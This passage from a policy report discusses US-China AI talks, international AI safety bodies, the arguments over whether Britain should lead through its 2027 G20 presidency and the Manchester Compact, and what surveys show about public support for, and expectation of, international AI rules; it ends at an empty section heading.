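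A few days later, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American policy institute IAPS, had proposed a more solid arrangement in which technical officials and companies would take part and a joint review would follow each incident.

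Shared testing is a little harder, because a rival may learn something about building models from the methods used to find dangerous abilities in them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warned that even a few months' technical lead could matter a great deal, but saw less danger in discussing non-technical subjects, such as how organisations should manage risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, favours limited sharing of information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect them, so that each country improves its own safety work without a joint project.

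The US government has moved towards cooperation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange wouldn't oblige either government to test models or to stop a company from releasing one that fails.

The third kind of small agreement is a prohibition on something that neither side wants. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with talks about other military uses. Trump and Xi extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons in November 2026, when they accepted the principle of keeping humans involved in military decisions. Nobody has explained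 how either country could check that the other complies. Checking may matter less for nuclear weapons, since a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The temptation to cheat is stronger in conventional fighting, where a faster decision can win a battle.

Agreements like these can give officials practice dealing with each other and make each side a little more confident in the other's good faith. In the assurance game, restraint is the better choice once confidence passes two thirds, so a small increase might be enough to justify it. But the Center for American Progress, another American think tank, had hoped that the September summit would start to create more time for safety work, and an alert channel doesn't do that because it doesn't slow AI development. In the week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions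 on China's access to chips.

### International bodies and appeals

Outside these bilateral talks, governments and researchers have set up several larger efforts.

| Effort | Dates and participants | What it does | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain; full editions in January 2025 and February 2026; about 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Summarises the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them | Nothing; it makes no policy recommendations |
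| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | First met in November 2024; founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests | Nothing; members choose what to join |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created by the General Assembly in August 2025; 40 experts sit on the panel, and all member states can join the Dialogue | The panel reports each year on the evidence, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue | Nothing; both cover only non-military AI |
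| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Launched in September 2025 by more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations | Asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should allow, with strong enforcement | Nothing; it is an appeal to governments |

These efforts do show that many governments want to cooperate, at least when they have to give up little. The efforts can also make later agreements easier. Negotiators who accept the same account of the evidence have one less thing to argue about, and national institutes that have tested models together may agree more readily on which results should count as dangerous.

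But none of the four has the full support of both the United States and China. China is not in the network of institutes, which dropped the word "safety" when it changed its name in December 2025. The United States did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, and in February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

The Global Call asks for the most and has the nearest deadline, the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on enforceable red lines. The British government now hopes to win support in 2027 for the Manchester Compact, a set of principles on human control of AI.

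## The cases for and against a British lead

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and its government hopes to use the year to agree the Manchester Compact. Critics of the plan also disagree with one another. Some want Britain to pass its own laws first, some want it to concentrate on using or building AI, and some doubt that a country of its size can lead on AI safety at all.

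### Convening an agreement

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for the compact, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

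Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs at a hearing that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" but was about to take on a convening role just when governments would have to make the decisive choices, according to the Labour MP Liam Byrne's transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham had already presented Britain as an honest broker in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

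Supporters of a British lead point to the country's expertise and connections. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI Security Institute employs over a hundred technical experts. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London. Britain is also on good terms with many governments, and Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, saw AI safety as a rare opening for cooperation even with Beijing.

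These assets would be most useful if the United States and China are in something like an assurance game, where each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. A third country could then build that confidence by arranging talks, drafting a text or offering tests that both sides accept. Each rival would search the other's draft for a hidden advantage, but a British draft might arouse less suspicion because Britain is not close to building the most powerful AI itself.

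China may not see Britain as neutral, though. Britain is a close military and intelligence ally of the United States, Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, and the AI Security Institute can test American models before release only because American companies let it.

The United States may not want a broker either. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. This does not rule out the compact, since a set of principles needs no new body, but nobody would be in charge of enforcing it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as further obstacles.

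In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to secure global safeguards against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That will be hard, since getting it is the main obstacle to such safeguards.

### Legislating at home first

Britain does not yet require at home what it wants other countries to accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. British law does not require AI companies to report incidents or to have their safety claims independently verified. Burnham asks for almost exactly these two things in his second and third principles.

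The committee also pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Britain has less to offer other governments as a broker if its experts can lose access in this way.

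The Centre Think Tank states this second position in the title of *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). Another British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued that Britain could earn the standing to push for international arrangements by first showing competence and commitment at home. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), a parliamentary committee on human rights made 20 recommendations in the autumn of 2026, including duties on the companies that develop AI as well as those that use it.

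A British law could also be useful as a trial, because it would give negotiators evidence that a statement of principles does not. They could see how a definition of "frontier AI" stood up in court, how much compliance cost, and which duties companies found ways round.

Byrne's committee and the government both want an international agreement, but they differ mainly over whether a dedicated AI law should wait for it. Ministers want the agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan also claimed that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there.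 John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training.

Narayan made a better argument in the October speech. Parliament's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors. The lesson for AI is that a law needs experts to enforce it. But the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter mills, and the AI Security Institute, though it has the experts, has no comparable right.

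Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and so outside British jurisdiction, as the committee itself says, which is a harder problem for this position. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a company that disliked them could keep the model out of the country. The Tony Blair Institute has warned that experts disagree on which risks are most pressing and how to test for them, and that developers know far more about their systems than governments do. A law written now could easily demand the wrong things. It might still be worth passing to protect people in Britain and set an example, but it could not stop a dangerous project in California or Beijing.

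### Competing and adopting

The third group would rather Britain led in using AI, or in building parts of it, than in writing rules. Tony Blair has said that politicians must adapt to AI or suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*).

Blair's institute argued for adoption in the paper based on its June 2025 survey with Ipsos. It said that AI can improve public services and economic growth only if people use it, and that many do not trust it enough. In the survey, 38% named lack of trust as a barrier, and 39% saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for the economy, while 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. Among people who never used AI, 56% considered it a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. The institute concluded that trust and use reinforce each other. It wants the government to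 focus on uses people care about, such as faster medical appointments, test whether they work, and teach people how to use them. A country that did this well could get more out of AI than its rivals, even if it had built none of the leading models.

Byrne's committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. But the committee thinks Britain will not adopt AI widely without safeguards, and it expects trust to come from these rather than from using AI. The survey does not show that using AI makes people trust it, because people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

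The Tony Blair Institute supports some regulation. It approves of Britain's practice of leaving AI to each sector's regulators, but wants the government to give them more capacity and fill gaps in the law. One of its earlier papers called for a national AI laboratory and a push for a UN framework.

Others in this group are more concerned with power. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that too narrow a focus on AI safety would make Britain lose international influence and depend on foreign technology companies, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends using British talent, safety expertise and diplomatic weight to give Washington and the AI companies their own reasons to keep supplying Britain with AI, while making sure Britain can cope if they stop. MPs made a similar point in July 2026 after the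 United States restricted access to some of Anthropic's models, as Times Higher Education reported in *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*.

Business leaders who favour AI adoption mean different things by it. The British Chambers of Commerce's *BCC AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) opens with the slogan that innovation "creates possibility" while adoption "creates prosperity". A later chapter argues that Britain's problem is capability rather than adoption, and another argues that auditing and governance must be central to AI leadership.

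Adopting AI does little to protect a country from dangers that begin abroad, and can make it more vulnerable to them. If a foreign AI system failed badly or an attacker took control of it, a country that relied on it in its hospitals and banks would suffer more than one that did not. Supporters of adoption could reply that a country with no experience of using AI would be slow to notice the danger. That may be true, but it is an argument for expertise, which the AI Security Institute already supplies.

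### Leaving it to larger powers

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China must work together to prevent an AI catastrophe, and proposed that their leaders start by talking to each other. On this fourth view, only the two countries whose companies build the most powerful systems can agree to limit them, and a third country can at best host their talks.

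Other writers favour larger institutions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules to sell to the bloc's roughly 450 million people, and often follow them everywhere because one set of rules is cheaper than two. Britain has about 70 million people and cannot expect the same effect. The case for the UN is that it includes nearly every country. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by a UN advisory body, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

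A theory about the world economy supports the idea that a country must be large to lead. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that a stable world economy needs one country willing to lend in a crisis and keep its markets open. Political scientists later called this hegemonic stability theory. It rests on the problem of public goods, which benefit even those who don't help pay for them.

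Suppose a safeguard costs £3 billion a year and prevents £20 billion of damage worldwide, and countries benefit in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would gain £5 billion, so it would pay for the safeguard by itself. Britain, with about 3%, would gain only £0.6 billion, so it would not. If no country gains enough to pay alone, each may wait for another to pay.

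Kindleberger thought the Depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. AI safety may now have the same problem with the same two countries. A country's size doesn't make it willing to lead, so anyone who wants to leave AI safety to the United States needs to explain why it would take the job on.

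Smaller countries could also gain by paying for the safeguard, either alone or in a group. If it costs only £0.3 billion, Britain gains by paying for it alone. If it costs £3 billion, three countries that each have a tenth of the world economy could pay £1 billion each and gain £2 billion each, although each would prefer that the other two paid. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group can replace a dominant country if its members gain enough.

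However, money can't buy every kind of safety. Britain can afford to develop a good method for testing AI, which everyone can use once it has been invented. But restraint works only if every leading developer holds back, so even the United States cannot provide it alone. Hegemonic stability theory therefore gives Britain a reason to pay for research and testing, but explains little about how anyone could make both superpowers slow down.

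### Leading without being the largest

In *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three kinds of leadership in forming international agreements. Structural leaders turn power into bargaining pressure, for example by threatening to close a market or promising aid. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to put an issue on the agenda, find terms everyone can accept and broker the deal. Intellectual leaders change how the negotiators understand the problem. Young was describing individuals, usually acting for a government or an organisation, but the distinction also helps in judging a country's prospects of leading.

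Britain is strongest in intellectual leadership. Its institute's tests can change what other governments believe about a model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that several governments asked to learn from the institute's work after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. Young thought this kind of leadership usually works slowly, because new ideas need time to displace old ones. Britain's influence may therefore come too late if the decisive choices are due within a year or two.

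The G20 presidency gives Britain a chance to show entrepreneurial leadership, but only for a year. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, O'Sullivan (2023) urged Britain in *AI Safety Summit* to take on a problem-solving role, which is close to what Young meant by that term.

Britain is weakest in structural leadership. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* calls Britain the world's third-largest AI market, but it is far behind the first two. Young expected successful negotiations to combine different kinds of leadership, so even a clever British draft agreement would probably need a powerful backer. If neither superpower will back it, Britain might seek the combined support of other countries.

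### How a coalition of middle powers might gain leverage

A middle power has diplomatic and technical influence but cannot set global terms alone. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. The British government has named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security.

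Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* that middle powers cannot become completely independent of the United States and China. They recommend that each country specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with one superpower, pool its resources with other middle powers, or hedge by using several suppliers. Only pooling creates a coalition, but specialising could give the coalition's members something to bargain with.

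| Source of leverage | What a coalition could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Let companies sell AI to its members only if they meet shared safety rules | Companies may value staying ahead more than these sales |
| Chip supply chains | Withhold equipment such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips | Its own companies would lose sales, and Washington could retaliate |
| Talent | Attract researchers, or train safety experts whom companies need | Researchers can move, and American companies pay more |
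| Standards | Agree one set of tests, so that a company need pass only once | Companies can ignore tests that nobody enforces |

The clearest advantage of a coalition over Britain acting alone is its larger market. For example, an AI company might have to spend £1 billion a year to meet a set of safety rules. If it earned £0.3 billion a year in Britain, it would leave rather than comply, but if it earned £3 billion a year across a coalition with the same rules, it would stay. If the rules also slowed it down enough to lose a race worth £50 billion, however, it would leave the coalition's markets too.

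Agreeing on standards would require less of everyone involved. The Bennett School (2025), at the University of Cambridge, wants Britain to lead middle powers in writing AI standards that work across borders, and to direct a rising share of public spending on AI to British companies. It argues that a country with no control over the data and infrastructure behind its AI systems may be unable to audit them. Shared standards could spread even without enforcement, because companies like to avoid repeating tests.

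Members of a bloc need not agree on everything. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada start by deploying AI together, since neither has enough scale alone. Such partnerships are easier to form than a bloc, but faster adoption in two countries will not persuade others to develop AI more carefully.

The main reply is that a coalition cannot bind the governments that the leading developers answer to. Even a company willing to admit foreign inspectors could not do so if the US government forbade it. Rules for selling AI also apply most naturally to finished products, but the danger Burnham emphasises, AI building better AI, could arise inside a laboratory before there is anything to sell.

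A coalition might not hold together either. Brookings cites Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined only in June 2026, after France at first opposed its membership. So some of the countries with the most leverage over chips have already joined a framework that Washington leads, despite growing doubts about American reliability. Middle powers may have joined because they have no comparable framework of their own, which is an argument for building one. But their membership also suggests that they would side with Washington if it asked them to choose between it and a coalition.

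A coalition could still prepare for the superpowers to change their minds. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments in a hurry would probably use an existing text and set of tests, and middle powers could have both ready. The plan's obvious weakness is that the first serious crisis might be irreversible.

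### Factual questions that divide the four positions

People in the four groups value different things, but they also disagree about facts:

- Would the United States and China both hold back if each were sure of the other? If so, a convener could do a great deal. If either would race regardless, good drafting and a well-run summit will not stop it.
- Would AI companies obey a British law, or keep their best models out of Britain? The answer probably depends on how much the law asked of them and whether larger markets asked for the same.
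- What do other governments copy? They have already copied the AI Security Institute, which has no legal powers. This counts against the claim that Britain must legislate before anyone will follow it, unless laws spread in a different way from institutions.
- Does using AI widely give a country any influence over how others build it? A large customer can bargain, but a dependent one may not dare to.
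- Would middle powers stay together if Washington threatened to cut off their access to chips or models?
- How much time is left? Passing a law and learning from it could take several years, and so could building a coalition. Burnham's plan is the fastest of the British options, and makes most sense if the important decisions will come in 2027.

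## Do people want cooperation, and do they expect it?

Pollsters often ask whether people want countries to act together on AI, but seldom whether they expect it to happen. In most of the countries surveyed, people do want it, though they care much more about whether the rules make AI safe than about whether the rules are international. Apart from the Ipsos figure, the best evidence about what people expect is American and dates from 2018.

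### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. To find out what people want, they used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random.

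Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

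Respondents said which proposal in each pair they preferred, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A computer assigned the features at random, so international proposals were on average the same as national ones in every other way, and if people chose them more often, it was because they were international.

People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. They were 2.9 points more likely to choose an international proposal than a national one, and also 2.9 points more likely to choose rules written by governments than rules written by firms.

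These figures understate the preferences. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals were national or both were international, so the level could not affect the choice. All of the 2.9 points must come from the other 57% of pairs, where the gap was therefore about 5 points (2.9 ÷ 0.57). This means that about 53% of people chose the international proposal when the alternative was national. By the same calculation, about 61% chose safety when the alternative was innovation.

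### What a small average can hide

Suppose 100 people choose between two proposals that differ only in whether the rules are national or international, and 53 choose the international one. It may be that 94 of them don't care and choose at random, while the other six always want international rules (47 + 6 = 53). Or 53 may care deeply about having international rules, and 47 just as deeply about having national ones. A government that dropped the international part of its plan would anger very few people in the first case, but about half the country in the second.

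The result does not prove that a majority prefers international rules, and most people could even lean the other way. If 60 of 100 people slightly preferred national rules and chose the international proposal 45% of the time, while the other 40 strongly preferred international rules and chose it 65% of the time, the total would again be 53 (27 + 26).

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether respondents' own country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference between international and national rules, though one might have expected them to prefer national ones. This suggests that, at least on average across the seven countries, people divide into the keen and the indifferent more than into supporters and opponents.

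People seem to like both national and international proposals. International ones scored only 0.06 points higher, but even the less popular features had average ratings above 4, the middle of the scale. The small effect therefore doesn't mean that people dislike cooperation. The experiment didn't let people choose both approaches, although countries usually carry out international agreements through their own laws.

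Lundgren and Tallberg also described the international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries", so respondents were comparing national rules with an agreement that, in the question, governments had already reached. This helps to separate whether people want cooperation from whether they expect it. The separation may not be complete, because some respondents might have chosen the national proposal because they thought governments would ignore an international agreement. If many people did this, the experiment understates how many would like an agreement that worked.

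### How Britain, the United States and China differ

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a proposal. A minus sign means they preferred the alternative, and figures in brackets are too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Governments rather than firms | International rather than national |
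|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |

Britons had the strongest preference for safety and also favoured international rules. Americans had no clear preference about the level at which rules are set, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because people in the two leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing control. That is plausible, but China and the United States differ from the other five countries in many other ways, and two cases are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

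The gap between Britain and the United States is also uncertain. The British figure has a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way, so the true preference could be from about 0.5 to 6.2 points. The difference between the two countries is 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1, so it just misses the usual standard for concluding that Britons are keener than Americans. The difference between Britain and China is 7.4 points and easily meets that standard.

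The British margin is wide mainly because of the weighting. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and only 3% of the British respondents had little formal education. The polling company, Dynata, gave these people extra weight, so some counted as much as 16 average respondents. Without weights, the results for all seven countries were similar or slightly stronger.

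On this evidence, the public in the two countries whose agreement matters most is the least interested in international rules. But being less interested is not the same as being opposed. The regression results imply how often people would choose a given proposal over an average alternative. For safety rules written by governments, the figures are:

| Country | If the rules are international | If the rules are national |
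|---|---|---|
| China | 54% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 65% | 62% |
| United States | 60% | 60% |

A Chinese or American government would probably not be going against public opinion if it signed an international safety agreement. In Britain, support for international rules would fall from 65% to 43% if their purpose were innovation instead of safety, so a British government risks more public opposition from an agreement that looks weak on safety than from one that looks foreign.

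People can also prefer national rules and still want governments to work together. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that students at leading Chinese universities leaned towards seeing cooperation with the United States as necessary for developing AI safely. These students are not typical of the Chinese public, though.

### How firm these preferences are

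People's interest in international rules was 5.0 points for warfare, 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. The gap between warfare and policing makes sense, because military AI threatens people in other countries, whereas a police force mostly affects its own citizens. A dangerous frontier model could also do harm across borders, so people might want international rules for it at least as much as for weapons. This is a guess, because the experiment had no questions on frontier AI.

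The preference for international rules also varied with the order in which people saw the subjects. It was 2.8 points stronger for a subject that came third than for one that came first, a large difference for an effect that averages 2.9 points. People may have come to like the idea more as they thought about it, or they may have been answering without much conviction. They also chose the first-listed proposal 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal more than being international did. Random assignment keeps this habit from distorting the results, but the habit suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion.

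Some respondents paid little attention to the questions. One question told people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and 39% failed to do so. Removing them made little difference and, if anything, made the preferences slightly stronger. Inattention is therefore more likely to have lowered the measured interest in cooperation than to have raised it.

### Polls that offer no alternative

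Earlier British polls found much larger majorities for international action. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) presents a YouGov poll from 18 and 19 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. In that poll, 78% supported a global watchdog to regulate AI and 8% opposed one, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban AI smarter than humans. In 2024, the research company Public First found 68% support for an intergovernmental body to monitor AI.

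The 78% in that poll and the 53% in the experiment come from different questions, so the gap does not mean that Britons became less keen on the idea. YouGov asked people whether or not they wanted a watchdog, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked them to choose between two kinds of regulation. Someone who wants AI regulated and doesn't mind who does it would say yes to the watchdog, but would choose the international proposal only about half the time.

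In the poll on the watchdog, support was also high on both sides of the Brexit vote, at 85% among people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 81% among those who had voted to leave. Leave voters were keener than Remain voters on the treaty, by 69% to 60%. Many Leave voters had wanted Britain to take back powers from an international body. Their support for creating new ones suggests either that they see AI as a special case or that they weren't thinking about sovereignty when they answered, but the published results don't show which.

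A larger survey from the same month covered Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each country from 9 to 13 October 2023 for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (*International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, 2023).

| Statement | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | UK |
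|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts should test powerful AI | 59% (Japan) | 76% (UK and Singapore) | 76% |
| A government-backed safety institute should evaluate powerful AI | 51% (Japan) | 65% (Italy) | 62% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 40% (Germany) | 56% (South Korea) | Between 40% and 56% |

People often cite the last of these as support for international action, but every country could treat a risk as a "global priority" and deal with it separately, without an agreement. At most 13% disagreed in any country, but in Germany only 40% agreed, so at least 47% there took neither side.

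The Deltapoll survey is good evidence that people in nine rich countries wanted someone to test AI, but only indirect evidence that they wanted governments to do it together. Still, if most people in each country want testing, their governments may find it easier to agree on that than on limits to what companies can build.

### What might inflate support

The simplest worry is agreement bias, which is people's tendency to agree with statements. ControlAI reports that respondents supported every regulation in its poll, from a ban on deepfakes (86%) to a rule that companies must register large training runs (74%). It is hard to believe that three quarters of British voters had an opinion about registering training runs. Many probably took the question to be whether AI companies should be monitored, and said yes.

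However, agreement bias alone can't explain the support for a watchdog. Even if a fifth of all respondents would have said yes to anything, the remaining supporters would outnumber opponents by 58 to 8. The experiment largely avoids this problem because respondents had to choose between two proposals. Their small preference for international rules is therefore more trustworthy than a large majority in a yes-or-no poll, though the experiment tested a narrower question.

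Sponsors can influence a poll's results by choosing what to ask. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked voters about such limits. The British government was about to host a summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, and it asked whether people would support such an institute. Neither had much reason to ask whether people would rather spend the money on hospitals. The experiment, which two university researchers designed and registered in advance, included innovation as a rival goal, and most people still preferred safety.

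Respondents' limited knowledge of AI is harder to correct for. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three multiple-choice questions: which of four products uses AI, which of four companies develops it, and which of four things people fear it will cause. The right answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and the wrong answers included an electric pencil sharpener and the reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles. Only 23% of respondents got all three right.

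Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) found that a third of 3,488 American adults weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Another 36% said China and only 12% said the United States, although American companies build the most capable models. People who don't know which country leads can still sensibly want governments to make AI safe, but they are less able to judge whether China would sign a treaty, or whether a treaty would work better than a national law.

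None of the British questions mentioned a drawback. A global watchdog might delay useful products, restrict British companies or let foreign inspectors into British data centres, and some of the 78% might change their minds if they thought about this. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did mention a drawback in their 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They asked whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if this meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages" (*Topline questionnaire*). Among respondents who had read only a neutral sentence about the race, 48% agreed and 16% disagreed, though about as many (49%) agreed with spending more on military AI.

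Other respondents first read an argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about war, or a warning that also appealed to common humanity. Their support for cooperation ranged only from 46% to 51%. Even with a stated cost, and after a nationalist argument, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. They were no longer a clear majority, though, because over a third of people took neither side or didn't know. The polls differed in country, year and subject, so the gap between 78% and 48% support doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a cost. A pollster could measure that effect by mentioning a cost to only half the respondents, chosen at random.

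### Who has asked what people expect

At least two surveys, one by Ipsos and one by Zhang and Dafoe, have published figures on whether people expect countries to cooperate on AI. Others may exist, but the recent surveys that look relevant mostly cover something else. Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire has no question on whether countries will agree, and Pew's article on the AI race doesn't report one.

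Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent three problems from a list of five and asked, "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" The answer choices ranged from "very unlikely" (less than a 5% chance) to "very likely" (more than 95%). In the table, "unlikely" means a chance below 40%, "about even" means 40% to 60%, and "likely" means above 60%.

| What the two countries would cooperate on | Unlikely | About even | Likely | Don't know |
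|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 32% | 26% | 28% | 13% |
| Preventing AI cyberattacks | 37% | 24% | 25% | 14% |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 37% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| Supporting people who lose their jobs to automation | 44% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy | 45% | 22% | 18% | 15% |

Americans thought cooperation with China was most likely on AI safety and least likely on surveillance. In Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, respondents gave it an average chance of 48% on safety and 40% on surveillance. One would expect surveillance to score lower, given how differently the two governments treat civil liberties. The difference suggests that respondents were thinking about the particular problem and not just expressing a general feeling about China.

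These Americans may not be less pessimistic than Britons, even though only 32% of them thought cooperation on safety unlikely and Ipsos called 58% of Britons sceptical. If everyone who put the chance at 60% or lower counts as a sceptic, the American figure rises to 59%. The surveys differ in country, year and question, so the close match is a coincidence. But the share of sceptics depends heavily on the cutoff a pollster chooses, and Ipsos didn't publish its cutoff.

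Zhang and Dafoe's wording also has problems. They asked whether two countries *can* cooperate, and someone who thinks they can may still doubt that they *will*. "Cooperate" could mean anything from an annual meeting to a treaty with inspectors. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, so some of the 26% in the middle may belong with the "don't knows". The questions also came after the passage about an arms race, which may have made respondents more pessimistic.

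People may doubt international cooperation on AI partly because they doubt international institutions in general. In the same survey, 38% thought it likely that within ten years regional or global organisations would be unable to resolve important problems, and 26% thought it unlikely.

The survey is useful mainly because Zhang and Dafoe asked about both support and expectation. In 2018, 48% of Americans wanted their country to work hard at cooperating with China, but only 28% thought the two countries could probably cooperate on AI safety. This gap, found five years before the first AI Safety Summit, resembles the British pattern only roughly, because the question about support mentioned a drawback and an arms race and the question about expectation did not.

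The survey is eight years old, so it can't show what Americans think now, let alone what Britons think. ChatGPT did not exist in 2018, and few people had heard of any plan for a treaty. Since then the two governments have restricted each other's technology and, in September 2026, agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Either could have changed people's minds.

### Questions that come close

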